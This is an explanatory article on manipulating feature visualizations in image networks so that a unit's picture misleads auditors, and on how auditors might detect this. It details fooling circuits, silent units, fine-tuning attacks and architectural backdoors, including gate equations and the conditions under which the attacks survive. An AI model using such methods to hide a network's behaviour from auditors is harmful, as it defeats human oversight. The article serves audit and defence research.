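# Detecting manipulated feature visualizations in neural networks

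## How feature visualizations are made and what counts as manipulating one

Feature visualization is a technique for finding out what a part of an artificial neural network responds to. A computer starts with an image of random noise and gradually changes it until the chosen part responds as strongly as possible. A person then looks at the result and tries to infer what that part detects. The idea comes from neuroscience. In the 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired for a bar of light in certain positions and orientations. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019), a survey of the field, begins with that experiment and credits Erhan, Bengio and others with the 2009 version for artificial networks.

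Feature visualizations can mislead anyone inspecting a network that somebody else trained. Whoever controls the network can alter it so that the synthetic image shows a penguin instead of a rifle, while the network still processes ordinary photographs almost exactly as before.

### Units and activations

A network receives an image as a list of numbers, and each layer turns the numbers from the layer before into new ones. A unit is one neuron, channel or direction in a layer's outputs, and its activation is the single number it outputs for a given image. In the simplest case, a neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant, and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position of the image. The filter's outputs at all positions form a channel, and their average is the channel's activation.

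Directions are the most general kind of unit. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, write a direction's activation as f(x) = v · g(x), where g(x) is the list of numbers that some layer produces for image x, and v is a fixed list of weights, one for each of those numbers. A single neuron is the special case where v has a single one and zeros elsewhere. Researchers have recently favored directions because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. A common tool for finding directions is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activity from a small number of active directions at a time.

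### Climbing the activation

Activation maximization is the search for an input that makes a unit's activation as high as possible. In symbols the goal is x* = argmax a(x), where a(x) is the activation for image x. Nobody can try every image, so the computer uses gradient ascent. It works out the gradient ∇a(x), which lists for every pixel how fast the activation would rise if that pixel grew brighter, and moves all the pixels a small distance that way:

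x′ = x + ε ∇a(x)

Here x′ is the next image and ε is the step size. Activation maximization uses the same calculus as training a network, but it adjusts the image instead of the weights.

In a simplified example, an image has only two pixels, p and q, and a unit's activation is a(p, q) = 10 − (p − 3)² − 2(q − 1)². The gradient is (−2(p − 3), −4(q − 1)). With a step size of 0.25 and a random start at (1, 0), the search moves to (2, 1), then to (2.5, 1), and approaches the maximum at (3, 1), where the activation is 10.

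| | Image (p, q) | Activation | Gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random start | (1, 0) | 4 | (4, 4) |
| After one step | (2, 1) | 9 | (2, 0) |
| After two steps | (2.5, 1) | 9.75 | (1, 0) |
| After three steps | (2.75, 1) | 9.94 | (0.5, 0) |

The search is approaching (3, 1), the pair of pixel values that would be the feature visualization. A real image has about 150,000 values instead of two, and a real unit has many peaks, so the search ends at whichever peak is uphill from where it started.

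The computer evaluates the unit only at the points the search passes through. Suppose p lies between 2.5 and 3.5 in every photograph ever taken. Then the start and the first step are outside that range. If the function had a different shape there, the search could end at another peak, and tests on photographs would not detect the difference. Bareeva and colleagues exploit this. The images the search visits on its way form a region separate from natural images, and their attack confines its changes to that region as far as possible.

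### Keeping the image readable

Plain gradient ascent on pixels works badly. Nguyen and colleagues show an image that looks like coloured static to a human, but that a classifier confidently labels "bell pepper". Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), whose article *Feature Visualization* set the standard recipe, suspect that the problem arises partly because convolutional networks skip over pixels as they shrink an image, which creates checkerboard patterns in the gradient. They say they do not fully understand the cause. Their recipe has two main remedies.

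One way to slow the buildup of fine grain is to describe the image by its frequencies. Any image is a sum of waves, from broad ones that carry large shapes to fine ones that carry grain. The computer stores the strength and position of each wave, rescales the waves so that all have equal energy, and performs the ascent on those numbers before converting back to pixels. Olah and colleagues could not tell for sure whether this only speeds up the search or also changes which peak it reaches.

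The other remedy is to randomly disturb the image before every step. Static that excites the unit only when each pixel is in exactly the right place stops doing so after a small shift, so the process favors patterns that still excite the unit when shifted. Olah and colleagues shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by a factor between 0.95 and 1.05, rotated it by up to five degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. They did this 2,560 times.

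Later researchers use the same basic procedure with different settings, such as the number of optimization steps. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, ran 1,000 steps on three convolutional networks and a vision transformer, a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, normally ran 512 steps but stopped after 6 or 32 for some images because those results looked best. They said there is no principled way to choose. A visualization therefore depends on how it was made as well as on the unit it represents.

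### Synthetic images and top-activating images

A simpler way to learn what a unit responds to is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and keep the ones with the highest activations. Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2024), in *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, describe both approaches as searches for the x that maximizes a(x). Searching a dataset gives a set of top-activating images, which they call natural feature visualization, while searching all possible images gives synthetic feature visualization. From here on, "feature visualization" means the synthetic kind, and "probe dataset" means the collection of photographs.

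Photographs are easy to recognize but ambiguous. Nguyen and colleagues point out that if a unit responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, the photograph alone does not show whether the unit is responding to the bird or the branch. The collection may not contain an image that would settle the question. Olah and colleagues' main argument for optimization was that it can in principle separate what drives a unit from what merely tends to appear alongside it. They also acknowledged that photographs have the advantage of showing a range of weak and strong responses, while optimization usually yields one extreme example.

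In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue that synthetic images drift away from natural ones, and that dataset searches tend to return images that only just clear the threshold for inclusion. A small change in the threshold can therefore swap many of the images and make the unit appear to mean something else. They support the point about thresholds with a mathematical argument and a two-dimensional toy model, so they don't show how large the effect is in real datasets.

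*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026), a study of a network that predicts human brain responses, shows how far synthetic images can drift from photographs. An image optimized for the brain's face area drove the predicted response about four times as high as a portrait photograph did. A gap of that size is normal in an unmanipulated network. It also makes synthetic images easy to tell apart from photographs by activation alone, which a manipulator could use to make a network treat the two differently.

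### What counts as manipulation

Geirhos and colleagues call a visualization method unreliable if someone can change a unit's visualization without changing the unit's behaviour on relevant test data. Their formula describes a different failure, in which two units have the same visualization but behave differently. Neither definition implies the other. For example, a method that returned a grey square for every unit would meet the formula, yet nobody could ever change its output. The formula is closer to the subject of their impossibility theorems, which concern how little one can infer about the rest of a function from its peak. The verbal definition captures manipulation, which is a deliberate change that alters what an explanation of a unit shows while leaving the unit's behaviour on ordinary inputs nearly the same.

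A demonstration by Bareeva and colleagues fits this closely. They built a weapon detector on top of CLIP, a widely used image model, and trained it on false labels so that it classified assault rifles as harmless. Then they altered the network until the visualization of its assault-rifle direction resembled a gentoo penguin. On a scale where 1 means identical images, its similarity to the target photograph rose from 0.60 to 0.88. The direction still separated rifles from other images perfectly, and the detector caught 98.04 percent of other weapons, down from 99.30 percent. However, the direction's ability to pick out penguins, measured on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.50 to 0.62. Applying "nearly the same" therefore requires someone to decide which data are relevant and how much change is too much.

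Some unaltered units respond to unrelated things. Unit 55 in layer mixed4e of GoogLeNet, an image classifier from 2014, responds to cat faces, fox faces and car bodies. Olah and colleagues showed this by optimizing several images at once and rewarding differences among them. Nobody altered this unit, so the verbal definition does not apply, but the formula might well apply, because a single picture of a cat could come from this unit or from one that responds only to cats. An auditor who saw that cat and then found cars among the top-activating photographs would see the same kind of mismatch that a manipulated unit produces.

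Other unmanipulated units have visualizations that are just hard to interpret. The standard visualization of unit 143 in layer mixed4a contains eyes and downward curves, and a viewer could reasonably conclude that the unit detects the tops of dogs' heads. More varied visualizations, some without eyes, and the photographs pointed to fur texture instead. One of the photographs showed a spoon whose colour and texture were close enough to those of fur. The mistake here would be the viewer's, and such mistakes are fairly common because people often struggle to interpret visualizations from unmanipulated networks.

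The definition is also hard for an auditor to apply, because it compares a unit before and after a change and an auditor usually has only the network as delivered. Without an earlier version, they have to infer manipulation from traces in a single network, and unmanipulated units like 55 and 143 can show similar traces.

### The supplier and the auditor

Geirhos and colleagues set out a threat model, meaning the assumptions about who can do what, in which the supplier may change the network in any way. The auditor's method stays fixed, and the supplier controls neither its settings nor the random image it starts from. Their example is a startup that wants to hide some of its model's behaviour from a regulator, perhaps because removing a bias would reduce its accuracy. Bareeva and colleagues also assume that the supplier knows what kind of random noise the auditor starts from, but not the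 particular sample.

That assumption is realistic. *Probing the Probes* (2025), a study of directions that stand for concepts such as "boat" or "horse", made its images with the public software library Lucent and left the random transformations at their defaults. Geirhos and colleagues also used Lucent. A supplier who prepared for Lucent's defaults would therefore be ready for many auditors.

The auditor needs the network's weights to run gradient ascent, but not the training data. This helps outside auditors, since suppliers may well keep their data private. The images can also reveal faults that are hard to detect from accuracy scores. Nguyen and colleagues describe a classifier whose visualizations came out in the wrong colours because a bug had fed it images with swapped colour channels. The bug had little visible effect on its accuracy. They suggested building the technique into testbeds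 for AI applications. Bareeva and colleagues list earlier work that used activation maximization to find neurons linked to undesirable behaviour and to detect backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted in a network. In the audit they imagine for the weapon detector, the auditor splits the network's activity into directions, names each one from its visualization alone, and then traces which directions drive each verdict. If the visualization were unaltered, the auditor would see a rifle pushing the verdict towards "no weapon", but the altered one shows a penguin, which raises no alarm.

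Researchers still use the technique widely. *SALVE* (2025) optimizes images from noise to show what directions found by a sparse autoencoder respond to. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) does the same for the neurons behind a classifier's decision, using a variant that holds the strength of each frequency constant and adjusts only the positions of the waves. *ADAPT* (2026) applies a similar method to text, searching for prompts that activate directions inside language models. In these uses, the researchers have no particular reason to suspect the network. Geirhos and colleagues recommend feature visualizations for exploring a network but advise against relying on them to confirm anything, especially in a third-party audit.

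The published attacks are all demonstrations by researchers on networks they altered themselves. Geirhos and colleagues added parts such as a fooling circuit, a small group of units that sends natural and synthetic images along different routes, while Bareeva and colleagues and Nanfack and colleagues retrained the existing weights. None of the three papers reports a case outside the laboratory. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the scenario may rarely be plausible and that they do not know whether it will become realistic, but they add that an interpretability method should not depend on everyone's good intentions. The lack of reported cases is weak reassurance, because an auditor who relied on the pictures alone could not have noticed the manipulation.

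## Inspecting the network for added parts

Suppliers usually name the architecture they used, such as ResNet-50, and its public definition specifies how many layers there are, how large each one is and how they connect. Before making any images, an auditor can check whether the delivered network differs from that definition in any of these properties.

The quickest check is to compare parameter counts. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, mostly weights. A count can miss a small addition to a network with millions of parameters, so the auditor should also compare the layers one by one and trace the connections between them. A stricter approach is to build a clean copy from the public source code and load only the delivered weights into it. If any weights are left over or have the wrong shape, the delivered network differs from the declared one. If everything fits, the auditor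 can make visualizations from the clean copy without running the supplier's code. They should also check that the copy and the delivered network give the same outputs for both photographs and random noise.

Nobody appears to have published a test of these comparisons on networks with manipulated visualizations. Bareeva and colleagues write that an auditor can easily detect architectural changes, especially in standard networks such as Inception-V1 (also called GoogLeNet) and ResNet-50, because the auditor has full access to the weights. This is plausible, but they report no experiment to support it.

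### The fooling circuit

The clearest target for this check is the fooling circuit that Geirhos and colleagues built from six units, labelled A to F. In their example, the network already contains unit F, which responds to feathers, and unit D, which responds to donuts. They add unit A, which is meant to respond to feathers in photographs but have a donut as its visualization.

The manipulated network contains a small added classifier, E, which receives the image straight from the network's input and outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. Two more added units, B and C, act as gates. Depending on E's output, B can block the donut unit and C can block the feather unit, and A adds up whatever gets through.

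Call the donut unit's activation x, the feather unit's activation y and the classifier's output z. Let k be a constant at least as large as both x and y. The gates are then:

B = max(0, x − kz)

C = max(0, y + kz − k)

A = B + C

Lemma 1 in the paper proves that A equals x when z = 0 and y when z = 1. An example is k = 10, with a donut activation of 6 and a feather activation of 4.

| Input | z | B | C | A |
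| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic image | 0 | max(0, 6 − 0) = 6 | max(0, 4 + 0 − 10) = 0 | 6 |
| Photograph | 1 | max(0, 6 − 10) = 0 | max(0, 4 + 10 − 10) = 4 | 4 |

The gates also redirect the gradient. While C is stuck at zero, small changes to the pixels don't affect it, so gradient ascent on A is in effect gradient ascent on the donut unit. The auditor gets a picture of a donut, although A doesn't respond to donuts in photographs.

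The constant k must be large enough for the connections from E to outweigh any activation they have to block. With k = 5, the same photograph would give B = 1 and C = 4, so A would output 5 instead of 4 and the donut unit would affect the network's ordinary behaviour.

Geirhos and colleagues repeated the circuit for every unit in the last layer of Inception-V1, which has one unit for each of 1,000 image classes. They shifted the visualizations by 100 places, so that each unit showed another class's picture. To make a unit show an image that no existing unit would produce, such as the Mona Lisa, they replaced D with a new filter as large as the input image and used the picture's pixel values as its weights. This filter responds strongly to images that match its weights, so the search redraws the picture with some distortion.

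### When a network can treat the two kinds of image differently

Lemma 2 generalizes the construction. It assumes that the natural images the network might receive never overlap with the images the search passes through while it visualizes the donut unit, from the initial noise to the final picture. There is then a function that outputs 1 on every natural image and 0 on every image from the search. By a standard theorem, a large enough neural network can approximate practically any function, so the proof uses such a network as the classifier. Adding the gates from Lemma 1 produces a network that, with probability 1, matches the feather unit on natural images and the donut unit on images from the search.

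The printed proof has a small error. Gate C receives the opposite of z, which would make A output zero for every photograph, and k is chosen based only on the donut unit. Using the same z for both gates and a k large enough for both units fixes the proof.

The assumption that the collections never overlap is plausible for the standard method. Geirhos and colleagues support it with their classifier's accuracy and with snapshots from a single search, none of which resembles a photograph. However, the lemma covers one search procedure at a time, and the search may visit different images if an auditor changes the starting image or the random transformations.

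For an auditor, the main limitation of Lemma 2 is that it only proves that such a network exists. It doesn't limit the network's size or require the classifier to sit in a separate branch. A supplier might be able to hide the same routing in the unused capacity of ordinary layers, and the layer list would then match the declared architecture. The mathematics allows this, but Geirhos and colleagues did not build such a network.

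### Why accuracy tests miss the circuit

Geirhos and colleagues' classifier was right on 99.49 percent of the images held back from training. It recognized 99.66 percent of the natural images and 99.31 percent of the synthetic ones, which came from many stages of the search and from units not used in its training.

The circuit was so accurate that it barely changed the network's performance. When it altered every visualization in the last layer, top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the network's first choice is correct, fell from 69.146 to 68.744 percent. Top-5 accuracy, the share for which the correct answer is among the first five choices, fell from 88.858 to 88.330 percent. The top-1 drop amounts to about 200 fewer correct answers on the 50,000 validation images.

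The altered network also behaved almost normally on less familiar photographs. On ImageNet-V2, a newer collection with the same classes, 9,952 of 10,000 predictions (99.52 percent) matched those of the original network. On NINCO, which contains only objects from outside those classes, 5,797 of 5,878 matched (98.62 percent). The paper's appendix also reports 99.49 percent identical predictions on the ordinary validation set, but elsewhere the paper gives that number as the classifier's accuracy, so the appendix figure is probably a mix-up.

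An auditor who has only the altered network can't make these comparisons, and an accuracy of 68.7 percent would not look suspicious. The network's structure is more revealing, although the parameter count depends on what the supplier added. Going by the published layer sizes, the classifier has fewer than 30,000 parameters, well under one percent of the several million in Inception-V1. A filter that stores one 224-by-224-pixel color picture has 150,528 weights, so storing a separate arbitrary picture for each of the 1,000 class units would take about 150 million, many times the size of the original network.

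### Silent units

The other method of Geirhos and colleagues needs no classifier and relies on the gap in activation between synthetic images and photographs. They added a term, Δy, to the original unit's output, y. Δy comes from a silent unit, which has its own filter and a threshold above the highest response they observed for natural images. Below the threshold, Δy is zero.

As a simplified example, suppose that the added filter's response never exceeds 8 on any photograph and that the threshold is 8. A photograph with a response of 7 gives Δy = 0, so the network behaves as before. A synthetic image with a response of 20 gives Δy = 12, which strongly steers the search toward images that increase the added term further.

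The added filter is a mixture of the original filter and an unrelated pattern. Because it contains some of the original, a search that raises y also tends to raise the silent unit's response, and eventually pushes it over the threshold. From then on, the unrelated pattern dominates the gradient and steers the image towards the picture the supplier chose.

Geirhos and colleagues applied this method to a layer of ResNet-50 with 512 units. Afterwards, all of them had nearly identical visualizations, while top-1 and top-5 accuracy did not change. Every prediction on ImageNet-V2 and NINCO also stayed the same. The method also worked on an earlier layer, on two layers at once, and on an adversarially trained network, where it slightly reduced accuracy.

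An auditor who looked at several of those units would immediately notice that their pictures were identical. But the demonstration used the same picture by choice, and a supplier with something to hide would probably alter a single unit or choose a plausible picture for each one. Checking the parameter count helps only when the change is large. A second set of filters for the whole layer adds about 2.4 million weights, roughly nine percent of ResNet-50's total, but a silent unit attached to just one of the layer's 512 units adds fewer than 5,000.

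### Traces of the added parts

The fooling circuit needs a branch that runs from the input image to units near the end of the network. A standard Inception-V1 has no such branch. Ordinary ResNets have shortcuts, but these usually skip only a few layers, and their positions are part of the public definition. A custom network might have a legitimate branch from the input, such as one that rejects blurred images or images that aren't photographs. The auditor would then need to find out what the branch's output controls. A branch that rejects bad images only needs to block the network's output, so there is no obvious need for it to switch individual units on and off.

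*Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022), a paper on hidden behaviour built into a network's structure, suggests looking for unusual components by eye or with interval bound propagation, which uses the range of allowed pixel values to calculate the range of outputs each component could produce. The paper recommends looking for components whose outputs always stay within fixed bounds. The classifier in a fooling circuit fits that description because its output lies between 0 and 1, but so do the gates in many ordinary networks. The paper did not test the technique on fooling circuits.

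A filter as large as the image is easier to judge. The auditor can display its weights as a picture, which will show the Mona Lisa if the supplier copied it into them. Some ordinary networks, especially small ones for small images, also have one weight per pixel in their first layer, so the auditor needs the declared architecture to tell whether a filter's size is suspicious. An image-sized filter would be a clear anomaly in a standard convolutional network such as ResNet-50, where the largest filters are seven pixels wide. A supplier can avoid leaving this trace by swapping visualizations between existing units, which requires no stored picture.

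Units that never fire on photographs are much weaker evidence. Silent units are designed to stay at zero on photographs, and k holds gate B in the fooling circuit at zero whenever the classifier correctly recognizes a photograph. But ordinary training also produces plenty of dead units, which stay at zero on all available data. Kobayashi and Shouno (2020), in *Interpretation of ResNet by Visualization of Preferred Stimulus in Receptive Fields*, trained a ResNet-34 in the usual way and found 13 channels near its input that gave no output for any validation image, compared with two in a version without shortcuts.

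There can be far more dead units than that. *Maxwell's Demon at Work* (2024) reports that a significant fraction of the 3,904 filters in a ResNet-18 died during training, particularly when the network learned in large steps, and that stronger regularization (a penalty that keeps weights small) increased the proportion. *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers* (2024) describes a language network that had stopped using about 30 percent of its hidden units early in training. All of those units could be disabled for the rest of the training run, whereas disabling the same number at random made performance collapse.

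An auditor might try to separate silent units from ordinary dead ones by forcing them to activate and watching for changes in the output. An experiment by Kobayashi and Shouno suggests that this would produce false alarms. They added random noise to the 13 inactive channels of their unmanipulated ResNet-34, and its error on the validation images rose sharply. In the network without shortcuts, adding noise to the two inactive channels had almost no effect. They speculate that the shortcuts let later layers use the same channels for other features, so a channel can be silent in one layer and still matter in later ones.

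Removing the inactive parts and repeating the visualization may be more informative. If a silent unit produced the false picture, removing it leaves only y, and the original picture should return. Removing gate B from a fooling circuit would leave the search with no gradient to follow, because C is also zero for synthetic images. Neither removal would change the network's behaviour on photographs. These predictions follow from the equations, but nobody has tried the test, and ordinary dead units may also affect visualizations somewhat.

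The other units keep their true visualizations, which is the remaining trace of the manipulation and a limitation that Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge in their method. The fooling circuit changes the visualization of A, but the donut unit still shows a donut and the feather unit still shows feathers. An auditor who visualized all three would find that A has the same visualization as one of its inputs but behaves like the other. With silent units, the auditor could recover the true visualization by visualizing y before the network adds Δy to it.

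Similar pictures in different places are not suspicious by themselves. Kobayashi and Shouno found that a channel often had similar characteristics in several layers of their ResNet, because the shortcut connections carry information forward. Comparing pictures is laborious in a network with thousands of units. An auditor who visualized only the final layer would also not see the originals.

### How well people and programs find added parts

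The best evidence on manual inspection comes from research on architectural backdoors, which are built into a network's structure instead of its learned weights. In *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) gave 14 machine learning practitioners the code that defined two models for processing images and text. Each model had a clean version and a version with added code that changed the model's behaviour when a secret trigger appeared. The added code made up about 1 to 1.5 percent of the file.

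The participants first had 15 minutes to choose which version of each model they preferred, with no mention of security. Eight of the 14 preferred the altered version of one model, and ten preferred the altered version of the other. Nobody raised a security concern. The researchers then warned them that there might be a backdoor, described roughly how it would behave, and gave them another five minutes. Only one person found the added mechanism, and only in one of the two models. Several others flagged harmless parts of the code.

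The study followed the procedure of *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles* (Langford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024), whose backdoors used common components such as activation functions and pooling layers. Added parts are hard to recognize by type when they are made from familiar components. This is also true of a fooling circuit, which consists of ordinary convolutions, additions and cut-offs at zero.

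Briglia and colleagues caution that 14 people are too few to estimate a detection rate. Their task was easier than an audit because participants received exactly the right files, but harder because they had only a few minutes and did not know which version was clean. An automatic comparison with a trusted original would have highlighted every changed line. The study is therefore good evidence against reading unfamiliar code and hoping to notice something odd, but it provides little evidence about comparing a network with a known reference.

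Programs can check structure more thoroughly, but they also flag ordinary networks. In *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025) describe a program for detecting leaks between users whose requests a server processes together. It tracks whose data could have influenced each value in the network. They ran it on 1,680 public model files and proved that 361 were free of such leaks, at least for the input sizes they checked. Another 269 leaked information because a standard operation for compressing numbers calculates a minimum and maximum across all the requests in a group. The remaining 1,050 were neither proved free of leaks nor shown to have them. Checking took less than 30 minutes per model, even for the most complex ones.

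This approach works because it relies on the simple rule that one user's output must not depend on another user's input. There is no equally simple rule for fooling circuits, since every unit in an image network is supposed to depend on the image. A program could list all the paths from the input to a given unit and compare them with the declared architecture, but someone would still have to decide whether an unexpected path was legitimate.

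Scanners that look for suspicious structures face the same difficulty. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) reports that a scanner called Guardian had checked 4.47 million versions of public models and produced 352,000 findings of all kinds, including some it labelled architectural backdoors. Nobody had publicly shown that the dormant branches in those models could be triggered, so the survey treats them as suspicious rather than as confirmed attacks. It also notes that basic inspection may catch obvious branches but often misses more sophisticated designs, such as those a compromised compiler inserts while preparing a network to run. An auditor should therefore inspect the version that will be used.

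### Custom architectures

These comparisons all require a trustworthy reference. If a supplier says that a network is a standard ResNet-50, the auditor can get the definition from somebody else. But a supplier that designed the architecture also writes its definition, and can include the extra branch under a harmless name so that the delivered network matches its description.

*Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* warns that backdoors would be much harder to spot by eye in networks designed by automated search, which are already irregular and complex. Standard networks can also look different after legitimate changes. Converting a network to another file format can merge or rename layers, and compressing it can add operations like the one that caused the alarms for Küchler and colleagues. A mismatch is therefore a reason to ask the supplier for an explanation, and for the unmodified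 version if there is one.

If a network's architecture exactly matches a standard one, it has no separate added parts, which rules out the fooling circuit and silent units as Geirhos and colleagues built them. This check does not detect fine-tuning attacks, which only retrain the existing weights.

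## Rerunning the visualization with different settings

An auditor can also look for manipulation by rerunning a visualization with different settings. Geirhos and colleagues assume that the auditor's method stays fixed, but real auditors can vary it, and a supplier can only prepare for the methods it expects. An auditor has good reason to distrust a visualization that shows a penguin if a small change of method produces a rifle instead.

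The auditor can vary the random seed, the start image, the transformations, the optimizer, the visualization method and the point at which the search stops. Researchers have tested only some of these changes, and most of the tests went badly for the auditor.

### Random seeds

The easiest setting to change is the seed, the number that determines the random noise at the start of a search. A new seed offers little protection against Gradient Slingshots, a method that replaces a unit's picture by fine-tuning alone (Bareeva et al., NeurIPS 2025).

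In one experiment, researchers altered ResNet-50's unit for wolf spiders so that its visualization resembled a photograph of a Dalmatian with a tennis ball. They then visualized the unit from 100 random starts. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity to the photograph was 0.69, compared with 0.53 for the original network. The standard deviation between runs was 0.02 in both cases, so the false picture reappeared about as reliably as the true one. For the much larger CLIP network, they made only 30 visualizations because each one took 3,000 steps, which would also slow down an auditor with thousands of units to check.

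The manipulated visualizations reproduced the target image almost perfectly only in small networks trained on handwritten digits or tiny colour photographs. ResNet-50's showed the Dalmatian's eyes, its fur pattern and the green of the ball, but not the layout of the photograph. CLIP's showed a different gentoo penguin in a similar pose. An auditor who got the same crisp image from every starting point in a small network would have reason to suspect manipulation, but would not see such an obvious sign in a larger one.

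Agreement across seeds is weak evidence because unmanipulated units also produce it. Bareeva and colleagues took ten other units in the same ResNet-50 and compared a reference visualization of each with 100 visualizations from the original network. Average similarity ranged from 0.89 to 0.96 across the units. As an invented example, suppose that 98 percent of unmanipulated units and 95 percent of manipulated ones give consistent pictures. An auditor who began with a 10 percent suspicion that a unit was manipulated, and then saw consistent pictures, should lower it only to about 9.7 percent.

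Disagreement between runs would be more useful to the auditor than agreement, since it could expose a manipulation that works only from some starting points. But it could also come from an unmanipulated unit whose activation has several peaks, like the GoogLeNet unit that responds to both cats and cars.

Changing the random seed works no better against the fooling circuit. Geirhos and colleagues trained the circuit's classifier on images from 35 separate searches for each unit they used, with snapshots from 15 stages of each search. A new search starting from another sample of the same noise would produce images similar to those in the training set.

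### Start images the supplier cannot predict

Every seed produces a starting point from the same kind of noise. Bareeva and colleagues note that standard libraries use noise that averages zero, which makes the starting point predictable to an attacker. An auditor might therefore learn more by trying a different kind of starting point than by trying another hundred seeds.

The two-pixel unit from the earlier example shows why. Its true peak is at (3, 1), and p lies between 2.5 and 3.5 in every photograph. Suppose a supplier changes the unit wherever p is below 2.5, so that any search starting there ends at a false peak at (0, 2). The unit still behaves normally on every photograph. An auditor who starts at (1, 0), (0.9, 0.1) and (1.1, −0.1) gets the false peak all three times. But a search that starts at (6, 4) moves to (4.5, 1), (3.75, 1) and (3.375, 1), approaching the true peak without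 entering the altered region.

With real images it's harder to know which starting images would avoid the altered region. An auditor could try a plain bright colour, noise with a different average or coarser grain, a drawing or a photograph. The auditor should choose only after the supplier has handed over the network. Even then, the search might soon enter the altered region, or the supplier might have prepared for a wide range of starting images. Unusual starting images might also produce poor visualizations in unmanipulated networks, so the auditor would need to try them on a trusted network first. Bareeva and colleagues do not appear to have tested any starting images outside the expected noise, so it's unclear whether this would work against Gradient Slingshots.

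Geirhos and colleagues had used silent units to give all 512 units in a ResNet-50 layer almost the same picture. When they reran the search from a randomly chosen photograph instead of noise, the pictures still came out nearly identical. The photograph leaves the silent units at zero, but the search then raises the activations until the silent units determine the picture.

The fooling circuit might behave differently. When the search starts from a photograph, the classifier should output 1, and the gradient then flows through the true unit. In the example with feathers and donuts, the photograph would at first grow more feathery. At some point it might look synthetic enough for the classifier to switch to 0, and donuts would begin to appear. An auditor who saved images throughout the search could see both. This follows from the circuit's equations, but Geirhos and colleagues don't report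 trying it. They trained the classifier on searches that began from noise, so it's hard to say whether or when a half-altered photograph would make it switch.

### Transformations and optimizers

Turning off the random shifts, scalings and rotations produces very different pictures, which could in principle confuse a classifier trained on the usual ones. Geirhos and colleagues turned off all the standard transformations in the Lucent library without changing the classifier in their fooling circuit, and it recognized the visualizations exactly as accurately as before.

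Geirhos and colleagues trained the classifier on visualizations from Inception-V1, but it was also right 99.19 percent of the time on visualizations from a ResNet-50. That ResNet-50 had been through adversarial training, which makes a network harder to fool with small changes to its input. They add that a supplier could easily train the classifier on more kinds of visualization. Changing the transformations is therefore unlikely to expose a fooling circuit.

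A fine-tuning attack has no separate classifier, so it may depend more on the route the search takes. Both transformations and the optimizer, the rule that turns each gradient into a step, alter that route. Adam, a popular alternative to plain gradient ascent, uses a running record of past gradients to adjust the step for each value separately. Gradient clipping shortens any gradient that exceeds a set length.

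Bareeva and colleagues tested all three as defences in an earlier version of their paper. They had manipulated two networks, one trained on handwritten digits and the other on small colour photographs, and had designed both manipulations for plain gradient ascent. They then made 100 visualizations with each changed setting and measured their distance from the false target and from the original network's visualizations. A distance of zero means two images look identical. A good defence increases the distance to the false target and reduces the distance to the originals.

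| Auditor's setting | Digits: distance to false target | Digits: distance to originals | Photographs: distance to false target | Photographs: distance to originals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain gradient ascent | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| Gradient clipping | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Transformations | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Adam | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| All three together | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.19 |

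In the digit network, every change removed the false target, but only Adam brought the picture closer to the original, and only slightly. An auditor would have noticed that something was wrong without learning what the unit really detected. In the photograph network, the transformations alone removed the false target and brought back something close to the original picture. Adding Adam and clipping undid most of that improvement. The paper calls the combination ineffective, although both its figures are a little better than those for plain gradient ascent. It also notes that people often use the three together in practice.

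These results don't carry over to the attack as published in 2025. Bareeva and colleagues visualized two ResNets and two vision transformers using Adam, clipping and transformations together, and the manipulation still worked. Their proof that the search reaches the false picture covers only plain gradient ascent without transformations, so the attack isn't guaranteed to survive a particular change of settings. An auditor might still find a setting that breaks it, but no method for finding one has been tested. As a defence, the published paper instead proposes comparing the visualization with top-activating images.

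### Other visualization methods

The auditor can also switch to a different method, such as MACO, which is popular for vision transformers. MACO adjusts only the positions of the waves that make up the image, not their strength. This rules out many images that the standard search could reach, so it might steer the search away from whatever the supplier altered.

Switching to another visualization method, MACO, did not remove the effect of the manipulation in the one test that Bareeva and colleagues report. They altered the broccoli unit of a vision transformer called ViT-L/32 so that the standard method showed sea lions on rocks, then visualized the unit 100 times with MACO's official software library. The pictures matched a description of sea lions better than one of broccoli, and looked like tiled versions of the target photograph of sea lions. The tiling came from MACO's recommended transformations,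 which zoom in on 20 to 25 percent of the image at each step.

This test covered a single unit in a single network, and MACO is closely related to the standard method, since both describe the image as a sum of waves. A less closely related method would be a stronger test. Some researchers search through the inputs of a second network that has learned to generate realistic images, so that every image during the search looks roughly like a photograph. The fooling circuit depends on natural and synthetic images being easy to tell apart, and this method would make that harder. It might also keep activations closer to the natural range and leave silent units switched off. Neither group appears to have tried it. However, a realistic picture may owe more to what the generator has learned than to the unit.

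### Stopping below the maximum

The auditor can get around silent units by stopping the search early, without changing its start or route. If the search ends before a silent unit switches on, the added filter has never influenced the gradient, and the picture comes from the original unit alone. In the earlier example with a threshold of 8, stopping when the added filter's response was 7 would have shown what the unit really responds to.

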